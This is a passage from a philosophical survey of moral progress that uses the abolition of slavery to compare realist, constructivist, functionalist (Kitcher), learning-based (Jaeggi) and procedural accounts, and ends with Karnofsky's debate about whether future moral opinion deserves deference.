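Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks Cofnas has defeated Huemer's argument but helped a different kind of realist. Huemer believes in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants. Other philosophers, from Hobbes to David Gauthier, have held that moral truths are truths about what it is rational for people to do to achieve their own ends. If they are right, a process driven by self-interest could lead people towards moral truth. Slaves have an interest in ending slavery, and by resisting they can give their masters an interest in ending it too. Arvan adds that such theories predict how the change will come about, so historians could find evidence for or against them. Gauthier, for example, thinks rational people will accept fair terms of cooperation to protect themselves from the harms that markets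 do to third parties.

This reply changes what it means to say that slavery was always wrong. Arvan acknowledges that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal arrangements all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone. If a planter in 1750 grew rich from slavery, felt no sympathy for his slaves and died before any of them rebelled, it is hard to see how he acted wrongly under a theory of this kind, although people who say that slavery was always wrong usually mean to include him.

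Street's dilemma about evolution can also be applied to culture, which raises a further challenge for Huemer's kind of realism. People's moral beliefs depend heavily on conformity, group loyalty, fashion and whatever arguments they happen to hear. If these influences have no connection with independent moral facts, the beliefs would match the facts only by great luck. If there is a connection, a good explanation of moral progress should include it. But facts that cause nothing, and that people know only by intuition, add little to such an explanation. They do not help anyone predict when or where people will change their minds, and people may be unable to tell an insight from a prejudice by how it feels.

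Enoch's reply to Street is less useful here. He could say that evolution made people value survival and that survival is good, but culture has no similar link to the good, since almost any moral view can become fashionable. Huemer would say that his reformers provide the link, so his answer depends largely on whether they understand the good better than other people do. The challenge does not affect expressivists, constructivists or realists like Boyd, because none of them relies on moral facts that have no effects and that people know by intuition.

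### Injustice as a cause

Some realists think that moral facts do have effects. On this view the injustice of slavery helped to end it directly, whether or not anybody recognised the injustice. Arvan reports that Railton argued in 1986 that repressive systems breed unrest and so undermine themselves. Sauer and colleagues attribute a similar thought to the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, who argued in 1997 that unjust social structures are harder to sustain. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

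1. An institution is unjust when it disregards important interests of the people under it, such as their interest in safety or in controlling their own lives.
2. People have a lasting reason to resist an institution that disregards their interests, and many of them do.
3. Their resistance makes the institution more costly and less stable.
4. So unjust institutions are, other things being equal, less likely to last.

 

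A critic may object that people's moral beliefs, rather than the injustice itself, bring about such changes. Sauer and colleagues, citing a 2019 article by the philosopher Andres Luco, say that people often adopt progressive beliefs only after social change has begun, so the beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. As Arvan describes his view, moral facts are natural facts, and moral thinking evolved to help people cooperate by judging impartially what promotes their well-being.

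The causal account leaves much unexplained. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, so any tendency of injustice to destroy itself must be weak. Railton expected only an uneven trend, and only towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree. Buchanan and Powell point out that concern for animals has grown even though animals cannot mobilise.

It is also unclear whether the injustice explains anything that the suffering and resistance do not. Suppose one landowner faces a revolt because he beats his workers, and another faces an equally fierce revolt because he has stopped his workers from robbing the next village. If both give in, the revolts explain their decisions equally well, though only the first landowner was unjust. People may resist harder when they think their treatment is unjust and not merely painful, but then their belief in the injustice explains the extra resistance,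 and it could do so even if it were false.

A defender can answer that injustice explains a pattern. Somebody who knew about every escape and revolt on one island could explain why slavery ended there and still miss what slavery had in common with serfdom and colonial rule. An opponent will say that "disregard of people's interests" describes this common feature without a moral word. Realists like Railton and Boyd can accept this and say that injustice is that feature, as water is H2O. If so, injustice helps to explain history. But an anti-realist can accept every causal step and deny only that injustice is the same thing as disregard of interests, and the history of slavery does not settle whether they are the same.

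### Does moral reasoning drive progress?

Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that nobody knows whether societies improve because people reason their way to better beliefs, as many writers assume. Their main example is Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory that people who learn accurate facts about others often then correct inconsistencies in how they treat them.

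Kumar and Campbell cite experiments on trolley problems as evidence that such reasoning changes minds. People were more likely to rate pushing a man and pulling a switch alike if they read about the push first, perhaps because they noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations also fit the results, and that in one of the main experiments the order shifted ratings by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Someone who goes from accepting slavery to condemning it has changed her mind far more than that. Small shifts might add up if people reasoned often and the effects lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that follow people over time to test this.

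Historical examples are no easier to interpret. Hostility to gay people has fallen sharply in North America and Western Europe over about five decades. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 30 learn more about gay people's lives, and a different 30 become less hostile. The town is better informed and less hostile, yet nobody has reasoned from the new facts to the new attitude. To support the theory, researchers would need to show that the same people changed in both ways. They would also need to show that these people learned the facts first, because people who have already become less hostile may be more willing to make gay friends and learn from them. Finally, they would have to rule out causes common to both changes, such as education or an open personality.

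Even if learning the facts did change people's attitudes, it might have done so through their feelings. Rehren and Blunden cite research suggesting that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge of the other group.

They criticize the idea that large numbers of people reason their way to new beliefs. Huemer's mechanism requires only a few good reasoners whose views then spread by other means, so the criticism does not apply to it, though he has no comparable data. Hopster's appeal to consistency reasoning is more vulnerable to it. The evidence therefore does little to support either the realist or his critic on this point.

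### Past errors and present ones

If people have made moral progress, they used to be badly wrong about morality, and many of them felt as sure as people do now. Sauer and colleagues describe the worry that this supports scepticism. Philosophers call the argument a pessimistic induction because it infers from past errors that present beliefs are probably mistaken too.

The argument cannot easily show that all our moral beliefs are untrustworthy. To say that Aristotle was wrong about slavery, we have to trust our own judgement that slavery is wrong. A sceptic can avoid this by saying only that Aristotle's view contradicts ours, so at least one side is confident and mistaken. This shows that confidence is a poor guide, but not that we are the mistaken side.

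Huemer answers a closely related argument by comparing morality with science. He believes the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because experts say so. In most past societies, trusting the experts would have given him a false belief, such as the ancient Egyptian story that Sky and Moisture produced the Earth by mating. He still knows the Earth's age, because today's experts rely on a method that works. He thinks we can likewise trust our condemnation of slavery because a reliable process of reform produced it.

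The evidence is weaker for moral progress than for progress in geology. Geologists can date the same rock by different methods and see whether the results agree. The main evidence that moral reform is reliable is that it has led to views we now hold, and people in any society whose moral views had recently changed could say the same.

A more modest reply is that past error does not show that we are as wrong as our ancestors. Suppose a society starts with 16 grave moral errors, and each generation corrects half of those it inherits and adds none, so the number falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Every generation after the first can truly say that its parents were badly wrong, yet the fifth has only one error left. The reply depends on people correcting old errors faster than they add new ones, which is hard for them to check using their own moral judgement.

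A person can also consistently be confident of each of her beliefs and expect some of them to be false. If she holds 20 moral beliefs, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This gives her a reason to keep looking for mistakes, but not to give up her belief that slavery is wrong.

Past moral errors offer some guidance on where to look for present ones. People have often given too little weight to those who could not make them listen, and Singer argues that we still do this to animals and future generations. But people have also condemned practices that were not wrong. Sauer and colleagues list interracial marriage and lending money at interest among the practices that many societies once thought immoral. Someone who expects some of her own moral beliefs to be mistaken should therefore examine what she forbids as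 well as what she allows.

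## Moral progress without a fixed good

Huemer explains the end of slavery as a step towards a moral truth that had been there all along. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), uses the example of wheels to show that things can get better without getting closer to a truth. Wheels have improved greatly since prehistory, but there was no truth about wheels for them to approach. Other philosophers think moral progress is more like this. If so, ending slavery could be an improvement even if there was no fixed good for it to bring people closer to.

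### Progress from a problem

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, describes morality as a social technology that people invented to deal with a recurring problem. Our distant ancestors probably lived in small groups, as chimpanzees and bonobos do now. They could do this because they had some psychological altruism, meaning that they adjusted their wishes to those they saw in others without expecting a reward. But an animal that shares with an ally may ignore a stranger, and may ignore the ally too if the food is tempting enough. These lapses, which Kitcher calls altruism failures, led to fights, and making peace afterwards took a long time. He thinks that people eventually agreed on rules to prevent them, probably starting with rules to share and not to attack one another. He admits that the evidence is too thin to show that it happened this way. He offers a possible history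 to show that morality could have developed without divine revelation or the discovery of moral facts.

On Kitcher's account, morality's original function was to remedy altruism failures, and moral progress consists in fulfilling its functions better. He compares this progress with progress in transport. Cars and ships let people travel further and faster, but they also created a need for roads, signals and driving lessons. Engineers make progress by solving problems rather than by approaching a goal, so they can tell that today's brakes are better than those of 1920 without any idea of a perfect transport system.

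Morality also acquired new functions. Rules about sharing gave people a reason to produce more, so they divided up the work. Those who took on special tasks began to want to develop their talents, as well as to be fed and safe. Making room for more kinds of life became a function too, and it can conflict with the original one. Suppose a village must choose between feeding its poorest families better and training its most gifted musicians. Kitcher thinks people have to weigh the gains and losses together, because a change can be progress even if one function suffers, and a gain in one function is not enough to make it progress. Philosophers can make proposals, but he thinks they have no special authority, because there are no moral experts.

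Kitcher keeps the idea of moral truth but defines it in terms of progress. "It is wrong to start a fight" is true if people adopted the rule against starting fights through a progressive change and would keep it through every further one. Some questions may have no true answer in this sense, because two traditions could keep progressing forever without agreeing. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that progress is likely to last long enough to give morality the objectivity he wants.

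Kitcher's main historical example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of a slave woman. He did it, felt uneasy, and after months of reflection and discussion began a lifelong campaign against slavery. Kitcher contrasts him with Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow. Thousands of people took part in sales like this one, and Kitcher finds no plausible explanation of how Woolman could have detected a moral fact that they all missed. Woolman's journal is full of arguments with other Christians about their duties, and has no vivid descriptions of slaves' suffering. Kitcher concludes that Woolman's achievement was to start a conversation in which people eventually came to see that ignoring the wishes of slaves was an altruism failure. This is good evidence against a sudden discovery, but a realist could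 say that Woolman discovered a moral fact slowly, through argument.

Other philosophers doubt that Kitcher has found the right function. Catherine Wilson, whom Sauer quotes, points out that giving everyone a rigid social role may keep a society together very well. She therefore suspects that Kitcher added the function of widening people's possibilities as an afterthought. Buchanan and Powell object that his account cannot explain why people give moral standing to those who are no use as cooperative partners, such as severely disabled infants and animals. Sauer replies that parents love their disabled children and may campaign for them, but this reply works less well for animals, which have no relatives who can campaign for them.

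### Better theories and better agents

Wilson compares moral change with theory change in science. On her view, as Sauer presents it, moral claims are conjectures, like the claim that oxygen is the principle of combustion. Nobody can test such a claim in isolation. A judgement about late abortion, for example, depends on beliefs about what a fetus is, how doctors perform abortions and how abortions affect women. People can compare two whole sets of beliefs and find one better without having a final theory. Chemists in the 1790s had good reason to prefer the oxygen theory to the phlogiston theory, though they knew nothing about electrons.

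Wilson thinks that once people have ratified a conjecture in this way, they can say it was always true. They can say, for example, that it was wrong for Roman fathers to kill their infants even before anyone had worked this out. But she also thinks that the history of some moral disputes could be told equally well as progress in either direction, and that in those cases the disputed claims are probably neither true nor false. Slavery seems different, because it is easy to imagine someone turning against it as he learns more about slaves' lives, and hard to imagine the same knowledge leading him to support it.

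Sauer objects that we say oxygen always explained combustion because we think the oxygen was there. If there are no moral facts, it is unclear what makes the claim about Roman fathers true of a time when nobody believed it. Wilson could borrow the quasi-realist's answer, that "it was always wrong" expresses disapproval we now direct at the past as well. She would then be relying on expressivism, rather than the comparison with chemistry, to explain the word "always".

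Constructivists can also say that people get closer to the right answer, though they think the answer depends on people. In *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, Arruda (2016) argues that constructivists need to explain moral progress at least as much as realists do. On her account, progress requires that people can learn moral truths and act on them, whether or not those truths depend on minds. For a constructivist, it also requires that the right kind of moral judgement can move people to act. A planter who freed his slaves to avoid a tax would have improved their lives, but he would not have become a better moral agent.

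Arruda compares three versions of constructivism and concludes that only Carla Bagnoli's, which is about practical reason, can fully explain this kind of improvement. On Street's version, a slaveholder has something to correct only if slavery conflicts with his other values. On Korsgaard's, proper reflection would lead any rational agent to condemn slavery, so her version comes close to a fixed good.

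### Progress as a way of learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi adopts Kitcher's idea of progress as moving away from a problem, but she looks at how a society changes rather than what it changes into. A hiker can measure her progress by the distance left to the summit, but whoever invented the wheel was not working towards the racing car. Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, thinks that social progress is like the invention of the wheel, and that people understand what is good by understanding progress, not the other way round.

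Jaeggi distinguishes a society's immediate problems from its difficulties in dealing with them. If the rains fail and people starve, the society has a first-order problem. If droughts come every few years and it still builds no granaries, it has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs is preventing it from learning. A society progresses when it overcomes such blockages and so becomes better at learning, and it regresses when it becomes worse at learning. Jaeggi adds that if she woke up one morning able to fly, it would be strange to say she had made progress in flying, because she would have learned nothing.

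Jaeggi has a political reason for defining progress this way. European empires measured other peoples against a goal that Europe had supposedly almost reached, and used the result to justify ruling them. If progress is a way of learning, there may be many paths, and no society has to follow another's.

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, replies that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference of 1942 had learned from experience, but they used what they had learned to plan the murder of millions of people. Learning is also unnecessary, because things get better when a government bans a harmful drug such as thalidomide or recognises gay marriage, even if nobody has overcome a blockage to learning. Sauer compares this to a person who stops taking crystal meth and is better off even if he stopped only because somebody locked him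 up.

Jaeggi could answer that planning a genocide is not learning in her sense. She counts Europe's turn to fascism as regression, and she thinks successful problem-solving must fit with the rest of social life. She also says that a growth in productive power that goes badly for people is not progress. This last condition rules out the planning at Wannsee, but "goes badly for people" is a judgement about results, which her definition was supposed to avoid. In *Processual Progress, the Deflation of History, and the De-substantiation of Problems*, Wagner (2025) is also unpersuaded by both halves of her slogan "Societies do not have goals, they solve problems."

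Sauer also thinks that the political reason is a poor one. Jaeggi's definition still ranks societies, because one that has learned less has progressed less, and an empire could use that ranking as a pretext for violence too. He thinks it is better to make the judgement and reject the violence. The judgement doesn't justify the violence, just as reading better than seven-year-olds doesn't entitle adults to use force against them.

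To show that we are not simply preferring our own values, Sauer borrows a test from Mill, which is to ask people who have lived under both the old values and the new. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back, but France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. The planters had lived with and without slavery and preferred owning slaves. The test still favours abolition if the slaves' answers count too, and Sauer stresses that slaves never thought slavery was fine. But a large part of the dispute over slavery was about whether their answers should count equally.

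### An ideal conversation

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the idea that a good process can make a change progressive. It adapts Rawls's distinction between perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the procedure is perfect, because it reliably produces equal halves. A criminal trial is imperfect, because it is meant to convict only the guilty and sometimes fails. In both cases, there is a right result independent of the procedure. A fair raffle is a pure procedure, because whoever wins is the rightful winner and there is no further fact about who should have won.

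The article's test case is "democratic contractualism", a theory Kitcher published in 2021. He imagines a conversation among everyone a decision might affect. The participants have the best available information, regard one another as equals and sympathise with one another. Somebody asks for relief from a situation, the others agree that it is urgent, and they look for a response that all of them can endorse. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations, and on a pure reading nothing else makes it progressive.

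Slavery is a fairly easy case for this theory. Slaves wanted relief, and their owners kept them out of the conversation. A harder case is a society where everyone, women included, accepts that women should not study. Kitcher calls this false consciousness. Nobody complains, so the question never comes up. To remedy this, he says societies should check from time to time whether such restrictions are justified, even if nobody has challenged them.

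The article examines where this duty could come from. If people wrongly believed that women could not learn, better information would help. But suppose they had all the facts and were still content. A defender of the pure reading could not say that they were missing the truth about women's proper place in society, because on this reading there is no such truth apart from the conversation. Pointing out that men had once imposed the restriction by force would not be enough either, since a belief with a bad history might still survive a good conversation. The defender must either accept that nobody has a duty to change what nobody minds, or appeal to a standard outside the procedure. The article leans towards the first option, because people almost always find out that something is wrong by being told.

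### What improved when slavery ended

The end of slavery counts as progress on all these accounts, but for different reasons. An invented case makes the differences clearer. Suppose a foreign navy lands on an island and frees the slaves by force, but their owners' views don't change.

| Account | What improved when slavery ended | Was the navy's action moral progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Kitcher, 2012 | People stopped ignoring the wishes of slaves | Yes, if it remedied altruism failures without creating worse ones |
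| Wilson | A better-supported set of beliefs replaced a worse one | Not in the islanders' beliefs |
| Constructivism, following Arruda | People came to judge slavery correctly and to act on that judgement | Not in the islanders as moral agents |
| Jaeggi | Societies learned to question an institution that they had treated as natural | Not until the island learned something from it |
| Kitcher's 2021 theory, read as a pure procedure | Abolition came out of a conversation closer to the ideal one | Not until such a conversation had endorsed it |

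Most people would say that something had gone right on the island on the first day. Jaeggi could agree but call it good fortune rather than progress, as Buchanan and Powell do with a tyrant's death from cancer. That is a reasonable use of the word "progress". But to call the navy's arrival good fortune, she needs some idea of what is good for the people on the island, and a theory of how societies learn does not provide one by itself.

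### Whether a fixed standard returns

Appeals to morality's function face the same difficulty. People may have invented morality to remedy altruism failures, but this does not explain why anyone should want to remedy them now. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, thinks that Kitcher wavers between two accounts of the function, one on which it is to avoid the social costs of altruism failures and another on which it is simply to remedy them. If only the costs matter, a society that kept its slaves too frightened to rebel might have little to put right. If ignoring the slaves' wishes is bad in itself, the society has a great deal to put right, but that judgement relies on a moral standard, and the history of morality does not explain why the standard is correct.

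*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* develops this into a dilemma. If morality matters only because it makes our lives go more as we want, Kitcher has explained why morality is prudent, and people who think it matters in itself are mistaken. If it does matter in itself, something outside the procedure has to explain why, and the procedure is only a means to that thing. The article quotes Buchanan and Powell's remark that we can always ask whether coping with altruism failures is all we should ultimately care about, a question much like Moore's about whether pleasure is good.

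Kitcher asks anyone who rejects morality altogether what they would put in its place, since morality allowed people to escape the tense life of small groups. This is a fair question for someone who wants no morality at all, but it is less troubling for someone who wants a morality with another purpose, such as the glory of the nation. Kitcher also distinguishes accepting whatever rules one grew up with from adopting the rules that would be progress, but his critics are asking what makes those rules count as progress.

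Amanda Roth, whose view Sauer discusses, thinks that moral progress consists in solving problems, and that people may revise anything while solving them, including their goals, values and standards of evidence. One of her examples is teenage pregnancy. Sterilising every minor would end it, but on Roth's view a real solution must not create worse problems, and what counts as a solution depends on background values. Sauer points out that somebody who thinks humans should stop having children would welcome the sterilisations.

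*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* ends with a more speculative reply. A banknote has value because people share a practice of using it, and no one has to discover that value in the note itself. Perhaps moral facts also come from a joint project, one so central to human life that we could not understand ourselves without it. But slavery was a joint project too. In a slave society, one person really did own another because enough people with enough power accepted it. A philosopher who uses this reply must explain why the practice that condemned slavery created moral facts and the practice of slavery did not.

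The objection shows that nobody can call a function worth serving, or a process good, without making a value judgement, but not that this judgement must describe a good that exists independently of everyone. An expressivist or a constructivist could use some values to judge a change and later check those values against others, treating none as beyond question. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, would add moral facts to Kitcher's account to explain why some remedies work, and a realist may well find this more satisfying. Without such facts, people who start from different values may disagree about which changes were progress, and there may be nothing that makes one side wrong, as Kitcher accepts for some disputes.

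### Moral progress and the passage of time

The writer Holden Karnofsky urged people to make ethical choices that would still look good after much moral progress. Some readers objected that moral views simply change, and that each generation approves of the changes that led to its own views. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that he means changes the reader would count as progress, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, and not whatever changes happen to come next. He does not think that morality is objective, but he cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more. He compares this with taste in art, which he considers subjective but thinks a person can improve. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", though his view is closer to an ideal-observer theory than to Blackburn's quasi-realism. Egan's problem about mistakes that would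 survive every improvement applies to his view too.

In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that even aimless change would look like progress from where we stand. Suppose moral opinion takes 10,000 steps of equal length, each in a random direction. The typical distance (the root mean square) between where it is after t steps and where it ends up is

√(10,000 − t)

The typical distance from present opinion is 100 at the start, 50 after 7,500 steps and 10 after 9,900. Anyone who judges the past by this distance will see a long approach to the truth, even though the steps had no direction. The typical distance from the starting point after t steps is √t, which grows from 0 to 100, so a visitor from the beginning would see steady decline. Another reader made much the same point about people from 500 years ago, who might admire our technology and be appalled by our morals.

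Karnofsky answered that he had picked out particular changes, not claimed that today's morality was better overall. By calling these changes progress, he meant roughly that he endorsed them and wanted more like them. This sounds like approval by someone who already holds the later values, but people can have reasons for approving that do not come from those values. A slaveholder who believed that his slaves were content could have found out that they were not, and he might have cared. People can also think that their own society has become worse in some way, so "better" does not have to mean "closer to what we think now".

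The reader who described the random walk worried that moral opinion might change in a direction that is not reliably good. He did not believe that it changes at random. In his rough model, an opinion spreads more easily if it sounds good, helps people solve practical problems, makes those it affects happier, or leads its holders to have more children. In a poor farming village, an opinion that sounded fine but ruined the harvest would not last. In a rich society it might last, so sounding good could come to matter more. He allowed that this process might have produced some good changes, including the acceptance of homosexuality. But by Goodhart's law, what sounds good may become a worse guide to what is good as more opinions spread because of how they sound.

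He concluded that a person should defer to future opinion only so far as she trusts the process that produced it. Karnofsky largely agreed. He had asked what he would think after doing things he expected to improve his judgement, not just what he would think later. Suppose the parent learned that in 2100 nearly everyone will consider it wrong to give schoolchildren marks. She would have a good reason to reconsider her own view if people had reached theirs by following children with and without marks into middle age, but not if it had spread because it sounded kind and nobody wanted to seem unkind.
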